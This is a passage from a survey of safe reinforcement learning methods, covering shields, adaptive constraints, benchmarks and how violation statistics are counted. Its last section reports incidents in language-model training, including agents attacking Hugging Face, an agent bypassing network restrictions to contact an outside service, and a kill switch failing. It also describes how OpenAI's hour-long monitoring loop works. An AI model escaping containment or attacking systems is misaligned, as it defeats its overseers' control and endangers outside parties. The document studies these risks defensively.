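Adaptive shielding, an approach from 2025, handles hidden changes in the dynamics by estimating properties such as friction from the agent's recent movements and using them to predict which actions are dangerous. If a delivery robot's last few stops show that its brakes have weakened, for example, the shield can make it brake earlier. The robot has to brake a few times in the new conditions before the estimate is reliable, so the shield needs an extra safety margin until then.

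Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, also tries to predict the conditions. The method, LILAC+, describes the context by traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and the amount of sensor noise. It counts how often one context has followed another and forecasts the most likely sequence. The forecast then affects three kinds of constraint:

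- Context-based constraints set requirements such as the minimum gap to the car in front, and demand more distance when the forecast is for dense traffic.
- Adaptation-speed constraints tighten these requirements if the context is likely to change faster than the agent has recently been able to adapt.
- Soft-to-hard constraints turn the remaining safety budget into a limit for the next step.

The limit for the next step is

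τ = (b / N) / (1 + αR + β max(0, ρ − 1))

Here *b* is the remaining budget, N is the number of steps left, and R is the predicted risk. ρ is the predicted speed of change divided by the speed the agent can handle, and α and β are constants. With a budget of 10 and 50 steps left, the agent may incur a cost of 0.2 per step. If the risk and speed terms each add 0.5 to the denominator, the limit falls to 0.1. A safety layer then replaces any action that breaks one of the constraints.

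In the test, a simulated car had to merge onto a highway while traffic conditions changed. Without constraints, the car averaged 165.10 violations. Fixed constraints reduced this to 4.76, and LILAC+ reduced it to 1.55. Most of the improvement came from having constraints at all, though LILAC+ removed about two-thirds of the remaining violations. The average reward was 178 without constraints, 119 with fixed constraints and 110 with LILAC+.

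In the test, the program that detects the context reads it directly from the simulator, which is much easier than detecting it on a road. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the agent misjudges the traffic. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the constraints may be wrong if the detection or the forecast is wrong, especially after a sudden, unfamiliar change.

### Is there enough time to adapt?

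A safe policy for the new conditions is of little use if the agent learns it too late. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, therefore restricts the agent in advance. One neural network summarizes recent experience as a point in an abstract space, and a second forecasts where the point will be ten updates later. The distance A between the two points measures the predicted change.

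The method compares the predicted change, A, with a capacity, which it calculates from past changes after which the agent soon became safe again. If the capacity is 2 and the predicted change is 3, the ratio is 1.5, which exceeds 1 by 0.5. The permitted risk falls by a constant times this excess, and a shield replaces actions whose risk is above the new limit. The algorithm can also use the excess to penalize risky actions during learning.

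The formula may overestimate the capacity, because it uses only the changes from which the agent recovered. If the agent recovered from only half of the changes of size 2, the failures would not lower the capacity. A designer can compensate by choosing a low quantile of the recorded changes, but this makes interventions more frequent.

The table shows violation rates for the same merging task, averaged over ten training runs of 20,000 steps. The peak is the highest rate over any 1,000 consecutive steps.

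| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Penalty and shield | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Tomashevskiy interprets the lower rate in the first column as evidence of safer behavior right after a change. But the traffic in this test had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so each 1,000-step window contains about 500 further changes. This may be why the agent without a safety mechanism was no safer thousands of steps later than at the start. The results show that the mechanisms reduced violations in constantly changing traffic, but not how quickly an agent recovers from a single change.

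In the first column, the combined version's advantage over the shield alone is also smaller than the uncertainty of the estimates, and the shield alone did better in the other two columns. The paper does not fully analyze the reward, so the safer versions may have been safer only because they drove more cautiously.

### Forecasting the safe distance

Tomashevskiy also developed a method that forecasts a car's clearance, the gap to the nearest vehicle beyond what its speed requires. In this version of the problem, the context changes only between episodes. The method works as follows:

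1. It infers the context from the first few steps of an episode.
2. It forecasts the contexts of the next ten or more episodes and draws a region around each forecast, wide enough to have contained most past errors.
3. It predicts a pessimistic value of the clearance for the next several steps.
4. It simulates many possible sequences of actions and keeps those with enough clearance under the worst context in the region. If none remain, the car brakes.

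The region around the forecast was important. The table gives results for merging when the context had a 30% chance of changing before each episode, averaged over two learning algorithms with three training runs each.

| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint based on the current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
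| Forecast without the region | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Forecasting alone reduced collisions by only about a quarter compared with using the current context. Allowing for forecast errors reduced them by another factor of ten. The full method also earned the most reward. It kept the smallest minimum distance to other cars, so a larger distance is not always safer.

The method also reduced collisions on a highway, at an intersection and on a racetrack, but the separate figures for these layouts are unreliable. The detailed results give merging an average collision rate of 11.76% without the safety mechanism, while the summary of all layouts lists that figure for the highway and 14.76% for merging. Another weakness is that, according to the paper's pseudocode, the agent takes its first steps in each episode before the safety filter begins to check actions.

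All three forecasting methods come from the same author at McMaster University, and their main tests use the same small merging task from one driving simulator. The comparisons leave out the stronger constrained learning methods from other groups. The papers make a reasonable case that fixed safety distances are too crude for changing traffic, but there is no evidence yet that the forecasts work with real sensors or in tasks other than driving.

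### When the safe region shrinks around the agent

Even a perfect safety filter can fail if the constraint tightens too quickly. Suppose the delivery robot is driving at 2 meters per second toward a wall 2.2 meters away. It needs 2 meters to stop, so it is safe. A van then parks half a meter in front of the wall, which leaves the robot only 1.7 meters, and no action can prevent a collision. To be safe near moving obstacles, an agent has to slow down before the last possible moment.

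Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, present AutoSafe, which brings in a safe controller gradually. The agent takes a blend of two actions:

action = (1 − w) × learner's action + w × safe action

w = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

Here *m* is the safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge. The algorithm learns the value of *p* together with the policy. Halfway to the edge, the safe controller has a weight of 38% if *p* = 1 and 8% if *p* = 5. At *m* = 0.1, the weights are 85% and 60%. At the edge, the safe controller takes over completely. The random part of the learner's action also shrinks as *w* rises, so the agent experiments less near the edge.

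The blend is also meant to solve a learning problem. If a shield replaces different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, the learner gets the same result for all of them and cannot learn which was better. With a blend, a small change in the proposal still changes the result. Averaging two actions can be dangerous, however. If one action steers left around a tree and the other steers right, their average can hit the tree. AutoSafe therefore relies on the full takeover at the edge.

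Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on balancing a pole on a cart, regulating blood sugar, and steering a simulated quadcopter and a four-legged robot. It had no violations in any task. Switching abruptly to the same kind of safe controller caused an average of 50 violations with the quadcopter and earned almost no reward.

The zero violation counts depend on the margin at which the safe controller takes over. In the quadcopter and four-legged robot tasks, AutoSafe averaged one violation per training run with no extra margin and none with a margin of 0.5, the setting used in the main results. An operator who must find the right margin by trial and error may therefore cause violations in the process. With a margin of 0.75, abrupt switching also had no violations, and in the four-legged robot task it earned more reward than AutoSafe.

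The evidence for changing constraints is much thinner. In one experiment, two moving obstacles shrank the stretch of track on which the cart could move. AutoSafe adjusted its safe region with a formula fast enough to use at every step, and the cart reached its moving target without touching either obstacle. The paper shows this as an example run and gives no violation count over repeated runs. A similar quadcopter example used a stationary obstacle. AutoSafe also learned on a real cart and pole in three runs, but without moving obstacles. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that more dynamic environments may require changing the safe controller or the safe region during operation.

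### Keeping old safety while learning something new

An agent that adapts to new conditions is also prone to catastrophic forgetting. For example, a delivery robot that spends the summer on empty streets may forget what it learned about school traffic. A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Like any fixed penalty, this one fails if the reward from the new task is large enough to outweigh it.

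Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, replace the penalty with a hard boundary. Their method needs a list of the actions that could lead directly to an unsafe state in the old task. It then proceeds in three steps:

1. It finds every state of the old task in which at least one action is unsafe, and records the safe actions there.
2. It calculates how far each network weight can move, in combination with all the others, without making the agent prefer an unsafe action in any of these states.
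3. It trains the agent on the new task with an ordinary algorithm. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

The second step uses interval arithmetic. Suppose that whenever all weights stay within their ranges, the network scores the safe action between 1.4 and 2.6 and the unsafe action between 0.5 and 1.3. Every policy within the ranges then prefers the safe action. If a weight may vary from 0.45 to 0.58 and an update raises it to 0.62, the algorithm sets it to 0.58. The intervals are less precise in deeper networks, so the permitted ranges are narrower and leave the agent less room to learn.

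The guarantee covers only the old task, and only an agent that always takes the action with the highest score, so it does not cover random actions during training. It could even cause harm if the world changes. Suppose the robot learned that at a certain corner turning left is safe and turning right leads into traffic. Roadworks then close the road and leave a trench on the left. If the robot's description of its state does not include the roadworks, SafeAdapt will keep it turning left.

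Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds, Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple. Their agents remained safe on the old task while adapting to the new one, whereas agents trained with penalties such as elastic weight consolidation forgot the safety constraints. Grid worlds are a natural first test because a designer can list every dangerous action, which would be impossible for a robot with a camera. In 2026, Coursey and colleagues introduced three benchmark environments for safe continual learning, which could help researchers compare such methods on common tasks.

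### Relaxing the limit on purpose

A trainer may change a constraint deliberately because strict limits can keep the agent from finding a good policy. In papers from 2023 and 2024, Shperberg and colleagues studied agents that train under relaxed constraints but have to satisfy strict ones once deployed. Their curriculum moves gradually from the relaxed constraints to the strict ones and can be added to existing constrained learning algorithms. They report that the resulting policies earned more reward in deployment than policies trained under the strict constraints throughout.

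The delivery robot example shows how this can work. Under a limit of 0.05 collisions per trip, the robot could not shift its departures gradually from morning to the safe afternoon, because noon was too crowded. Suppose noon trips cause 0.06 collisions each, and the operator temporarily raises the limit to 0.08. The robot makes 100 trips around noon and has about six collisions, one more than the strict limit allows. It then discovers that afternoon trips are safe and can obey the strict limit from then on.

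A relaxed limit brings no such benefit if the robot has nothing to discover. The table shows the results of 1,000 trips by a robot that already knows the short and long routes and always follows the best policy for the current limit.

| Limit for the first and last 500 trips | Total reward | Expected collisions | Trips over a limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, then 0.05 | 6,842 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.10, then 0.05 | 7,368 | 75 | 500 |
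| 0.02, then 0.05 | 6,526 | 35 | 0 |

Starting with the looser limit earns 526 more reward and causes 25 more collisions. That is 21.05 reward per extra collision, which equals the Lagrange multiplier for these routes. The final policy is identical in all three rows, so the extra collisions did not improve it.

The last column also depends on which limit the experimenter uses. In the second row, the robot never exceeds the limit in force at the time, but it exceeds the operator's real limit on half its trips. A study of a tightening curriculum should therefore count violations against the strict limit from the beginning. The same applies to the ADRC controller, whose target starts at the agent's current cost and falls to the limit.

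Adapting to a tighter limit also takes time. If the limit drops from 0.10 to 0.05 all at once, a robot that can change its share of short trips by about 7 percentage points per update needs four updates to get from 47% to 21%. The three policies in between exceed the new limit. The operator can avoid this by tightening the limit in training before the strict limit has to hold.

Under a curriculum that starts strict and loosens the limit, as in the third row, an agent that meets the current limit at each stage never exceeds the final one. The agent gives up some reward early on, and the robot still cannot get past noon, because the limit never rises above 0.05. An operator who suspects something better on the other side has to allow some violations or let the robot explore where violations do no harm, such as in a simulator or a closed yard.

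## How much safety is lost or gained during training

An operator choosing among these methods needs to know how many safety violations each one causes before the agent has learned the task, and how much reward it gives up to reduce them. Most results so far come from each method's own developers, who chose the tasks, the safety limits and how to count violations. Shared benchmarks remove some of the resulting differences between evaluations.

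### What the shared tests count

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The robot can be a simple one that moves and turns, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot. Each combination of robot and task has two levels with safety constraints, which makes 18 environments. A step counts as unsafe if the robot does something such as entering a hazard zone or touching a fragile vase. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per episode.

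The table gives their results as percentages of those for unconstrained PPO, averaged over all 18 environments with three training runs each. The excess is how far the final policy's cost is above the limit.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final excess | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, no constraint | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
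| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 33% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The multipliers removed nearly all of the final excess, but the agents still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps during training as unconstrained PPO. The limit allowed some of those steps, so the last two columns don't measure the same thing. CPO kept more of the reward but exceeded the limit in almost every environment, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. They had no obvious reason to favor the other methods, since one of them, Achiam, had helped invent CPO.

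With the four-legged robot, the two Lagrangian agents roughly met the limit but didn't learn the task, earning 0% and 5% of the unconstrained reward. Ray and colleagues also point out that an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, without a model or a memory of past events, has to keep having accidents to keep learning about them.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) added walking and running tasks with speed limits. OmniSafe, a library of safe learning algorithms, lets researchers run the same code on these tasks. The offline benchmark DSRL scores only the finished policy, so accidents while the data was being recorded don't count against it.

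Real recordings may contain no accidents. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) notes that people who steer a robot by remote control often stop recording or step in when a collision is imminent. That prevents harm, but a method tested on recordings full of violations may lack the examples it needs when it learns from real ones.

### Seven methods on the same tasks

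*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe learning methods, six of which came from other groups. It used eight simulated tasks at three levels of difficulty and trained each agent ten times for 500 million steps. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25.

| Method | Safe tasks at level 1 (of 8) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Highest reward among safe methods (of 24) |
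|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O, a penalty that grows after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| FOCOPS, a trust-region method | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| CRPO | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The ordinary multiplier was the safest method but seldom earned the most reward. The fixed penalty did well at level 1 and badly at level 3, as would be expected if the right penalty depends on the task. Sauté RL was safe on only six of the 24 combinations, although it had been the best method in its developers' own tests. A different implementation or less suitable settings may explain part of the difference.

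Even PPO, the unconstrained agent, ended within the limit on two of the level 1 tasks (the two "safe" results for PPO in the first column), so we can learn little about safety from those tasks.

For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured the average excess over the safety limit during training at level 1, without letting safe periods offset unsafe ones. P3O learned fastest on average, but it also had the largest excess on nearly every task. On a task where a humanoid robot has to run within a speed limit, P3O's average excess was more than 25 per episode, which is larger than the safety limit itself. The two multiplier methods also exceeded the safety limit on this task, but all three methods were safe by the end of training. FOCOPS never exceeded the safety limit, but it barely learned to run.

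The PID multiplier led to less excess over the limit than the ordinary multiplier on every task where either broke it. This is better evidence for PID control than the mixed results of Spoor and colleagues. On two tasks, pushing a block and circling inside a boundary, all four methods broke the limit noticeably.

Tomilin and colleagues also tried starting from a policy trained without any constraint. On a robot arm task, every method except FOCOPS still exceeded the limit after further training. On a walking task, starting from the unconstrained policy helped, because agents trained directly under the constraint had become too cautious and stayed further below the limit than they needed to. Starting with the easier levels raised the reward on some tasks but not on the goal-reaching task. A skilled but unsafe policy can therefore be a useful starting point, but an operator can't rely on further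 training to make it safe.

The comparison leaves out methods that learn a model of the environment. It therefore provides no outside check on ActSafe, SOOPER or SBSRL.

Researchers also have few shared tests for constraints that change. Ray and colleagues proposed two experiments, one that moves an agent to the same task with new safety requirements and one that moves it to a new task with the old requirements. Tomilin and colleagues varied the limit between 15, 25 and 35 but trained a separate agent for each value. In their results, tightening the limit by 10 reduced reward much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. Their experiment measures how much reward agents give up for safety at each limit, but not how an agent behaves while it adapts from one limit to another.

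### Why published figures are hard to compare

Two papers can report very different numbers for the same training run. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route on its first 100 trips, then switches to the 21% policy for the other 900. The limit is 0.05 collisions per trip.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected cost of the final policy | 0.05, within the limit |
| Cost rate over all trips | 0.065, 30% over the limit |
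| Share of trips with an unsafe policy | 10% |
| Expected number of collisions | 65 |
| Expected collisions above the limit, without cancellation | 15 |

If the robot goes on to make 10,000 trips, the cost rate falls to 0.0515, even though the first 100 trips were just as dangerous. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. If the researchers call the first 100 trips pretraining, the run has no violations.

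The last possibility is common. *Bresa* (2025) uses a learned risk estimate that can interrupt a robot's action. In a simulated maze, the method averaged 148 violations over 500 training episodes, compared with 261 for the baseline. But the agent began with 50,000 recorded steps that already contained 6,034 violations, about 41 times as many as it then caused. The averages also cover only the best three of 12 training runs, so they make both methods look better than an operator with one attempt should expect.

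In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), agents trained inside a learned simulator, so they entered no unsafe states in the real environment during training. In a driving task, an agent that trained directly in the environment spent about 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe. The difference is real, but the comparison favors the simulator because the second agent's reward gave it no reason to minimize its time on the grass. The count of zero also excludes any harm done while collecting the data needed to train the simulator.

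Some studies count violations in separate test episodes. *CAPSULE* (2026) evaluates a method that pretrains on recorded data and then corrects unsafe actions, using ten test episodes after each training update. The method had the fewest violations on a simulated hopping robot, while TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier had the most but also a higher reward. Like Tomilin and colleagues' figures for training, these results leave out the episodes from which the agent learns.

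The choice of denominator also matters. *SafeManip* (2026) measures how often a robot breaks a rule in situations where the rule applies. It tested one robot model, GR00T N1.5, after each of three kinds of training, with and without demonstrations of the target tasks. The model's success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but it broke a rule in about 5% of the relevant situations each time. The more capable versions lost their grip on objects less often (2.5% instead of 4.4%) but broke rules about keeping things contained more often (8.2% instead of 3.8%). Good demonstrations of a task can evidently improve a robot's skill without making it safer overall. A robot that gets further into its tasks may also meet more situations where a rule applies, so its total number of violations could rise even if the rate stays constant.

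An average cost can also hide how bad the worst episodes are. The CPO policy averaged 19 unsafe steps per episode overall, but 139 in the worst tenth of episodes.

Results also vary by chance, because training runs of the same algorithm differ in their random starting weights and in what the agent happens to try. Tomilin and colleagues repeated each run 20 times and calculated how uncertain the average score would have been with fewer runs. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the average score in each direction. It shrank to 40% with three runs and 22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20, because the first three happened to agree. The Safety Gym comparison used three runs per environment, so small differences in it are weak evidence, but the gap between CPO and the multipliers is large and appears across many environments.

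Settings unrelated to safety can also change the ranking of methods. On the block-pushing task, a stricter limit on the size of PPO's updates raised the rewards of three methods from 25–34 to about 81. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had looked better before the change.

### What a test without accidents can prove

If every episode has the same probability *p* of a violation, and the episodes are independent, the probability of *n* episodes without any violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is

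0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A policy that causes an accident in one episode out of 100 therefore has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 episodes. The highest rate that such a test leaves open at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 128 episodes pass without an accident, the 95% upper confidence bound on the accident rate is about 2.3% per episode. Showing with the same confidence that accidents happen in fewer than one in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without one, and showing fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million.

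Comparing two methods also requires large samples. Suppose one method causes three accidents in 300 episodes and another causes nine in 300. Even if the two were equally dangerous, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time.

Training episodes also break both assumptions behind the formula. The policy keeps changing, so 300 safe episodes are evidence only about the policies that ran in them. Episodes from one training run also share a network and early experiences, so they aren't independent. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 73% chance that none of three runs will produce one, however many episodes each contains.

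To test how often training breaks a safety limit, researchers have to count the runs in which it does. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% at 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a failure, and ruling out 5% takes 59. With δ = 0.05, SOOPER's safety theorem allows up to 5% of runs to break the limit, so confirming this directly would take at least 59 runs. The test on a physical race car had five. Even if none of them broke the limit, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the same confidence level. An operator who expects a lower rate is relying on the theory or the simulated results.

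### Violations with and without a safeguard

The next table lists experiments that compare harm during training under a safeguard with harm under a weaker safeguard or none. The last column lists what else each safeguard required.

| Safeguard and task | Comparison | With the safeguard | Reward | What it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier with PPO, Safety Gym (Ray and colleagues) | Cost rate of unconstrained PPO | 24.5% of that rate | 76% lower | A cost and a limit |
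| Demonstrations, car racing (SPACE) | PCPO, without demonstrations | A third as many violations by the time reward reached 40 | 40% higher on average across five tasks | 20 minutes of human play |
| A person and then a learned Blocker, Pong (Saunders and colleagues) | More than 10,000 catastrophes | 0 | Agent still played well | About four and a half hours of supervision |
| Safety layer, ball and spaceship tasks (Dalal and colleagues) | With a penalty instead, violations in a significant share of episodes | 0 | Only this agent learned the spaceship tasks | 1,000 episodes of random actions per task |
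| Emergency stop, navigation (MASE) | CPO and a Lagrangian method repeatedly over the limit | No episode over the limit | Lower | A stop that works from every state |
| Interrupting risky actions, maze (*Bresa*) | 261 violations | 148 violations | 236 successes instead of 31 | Recordings with 6,034 violations |
| Handover to a prior policy, five simulated tasks (SOOPER) | Three other methods each over the limit on at least one task | Within the limit on all five | At least equal to other safe methods | A safe prior policy |
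| Prior policy and uncertain model, physical race car (SBSRL) | Higher cost when the method ignored uncertainty | Within the limit in three runs | Better than the prior policy | A safe prior policy |

These rows cannot be ranked against each other because an unsafe step in Safety Gym, a touch of the brakes and a lost life in a video game are different kinds of event. The comparison also differs from row to row. For example, SOOPER and the three methods it was compared with all started from the same prior policy, so that row shows the benefit of handing over control, not of having a prior policy.

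Safer training did not always reduce reward. The multiplier and the emergency stop restrict an agent that starts with no knowledge of the task, and both lowered its reward. Demonstrations and prior policies also guide the agent toward a good solution, so it can have fewer accidents and get more reward. This is the strongest practical argument for using them, but it applies only if the demonstrations fit the task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* reports that agents need enough demonstrations to learn the best safe policies, and that the data should balance variety against good performance.

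A checker can also disrupt learning. When Cao and colleagues let a safe controller take over abruptly and often, the learner's value estimates got steadily worse. They attribute this to sudden switches in the data between the learner's behavior and the controller's. AutoSafe, which blends the two gradually, avoided this problem in their tests.

Except in the first row, each comparison comes from the method's developers. In most rows, the last column describes a stage in which harm could still occur. Random actions in a simulated spaceship hurt nobody, but 1,000 such episodes with a real machine could cause more harm than the safety layer later prevents. For an operator, the relevant total includes any harm done during the recording, the pretraining and every failed attempt to find good settings.

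Tests on physical robots are few and small because someone has to reset the machine after each trial, parts break, some outcomes are irreversible, and noise means that researchers have to repeat a trial many times to judge one change (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Who Improves the Robot?*). The physical tests of SOOPER, SBSRL, Recovery RL and AutoSafe show that these methods can work outside a simulator. But the tests used small machines in prepared spaces, with too few runs to measure how often rare failures occur.

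### Language-model agents

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models that act through tools, for example by running code. In 2026, keeping this training safe became a practical problem for the companies doing it.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause followed a July evaluation in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources toward safety. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

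On September 20, an agent bypassed the network restrictions on an OpenAI training run and contacted an outside service. OpenAI stopped the run, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that OpenAI's incident report linked a wider pause to this event, and that a kill switch failed. MASE and similar methods assume that an emergency stop always works, but this incident suggests that developers have to test that assumption too.

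It is impossible to calculate a violation rate, the equivalent of a cost rate, from the public reports of these cases because nobody outside the companies knows how many training episodes took place or how many unsafe actions went unnoticed.

The monitoring that OpenAI introduced over the summer resembles a checker but reacts more slowly. Automated classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass possible problems to automated investigators. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers. A shield blocks an unsafe action before the agent takes it, whereas this process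 may take an hour to stop an agent that has already acted. At one action per second, the agent could take 3,600 more actions in that time, so isolation has to limit the damage.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) went further and proposed requiring a safety case before such runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This argument is harder to make for training than for deployment because the policy changes with every update. The developer has to argue that every policy the run might produce will be safe in the training environment.

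By October 23, a section of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company would resume frontier training with stronger defenses. The defenses include offline environments, and OpenAI used its strongest models to search for ways out of them. With this approach, the agent may still try unsafe actions, but the environment is meant to make them harmless, as when the delivery robot practices in a closed yard.

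The experiments in the table above used simulated robots, vehicles and games, and one small physical car. None involved a language-model agent. The 2025 work on natural-language constraints treats text-producing agents as a constrained problem, but this formulation is not evidence that an agent stays safe while learning.

Success with robots is weak evidence that the methods will work for these agents, because several assumptions may not carry over. Many methods rely on similar actions having similar consequences, but two computer commands can differ by one character, and one may be harmless while the other deletes a database. A safe fallback is also harder to define. The delivery robot can brake, but an agent that has sent private data to an outside server can't undo that by stopping.
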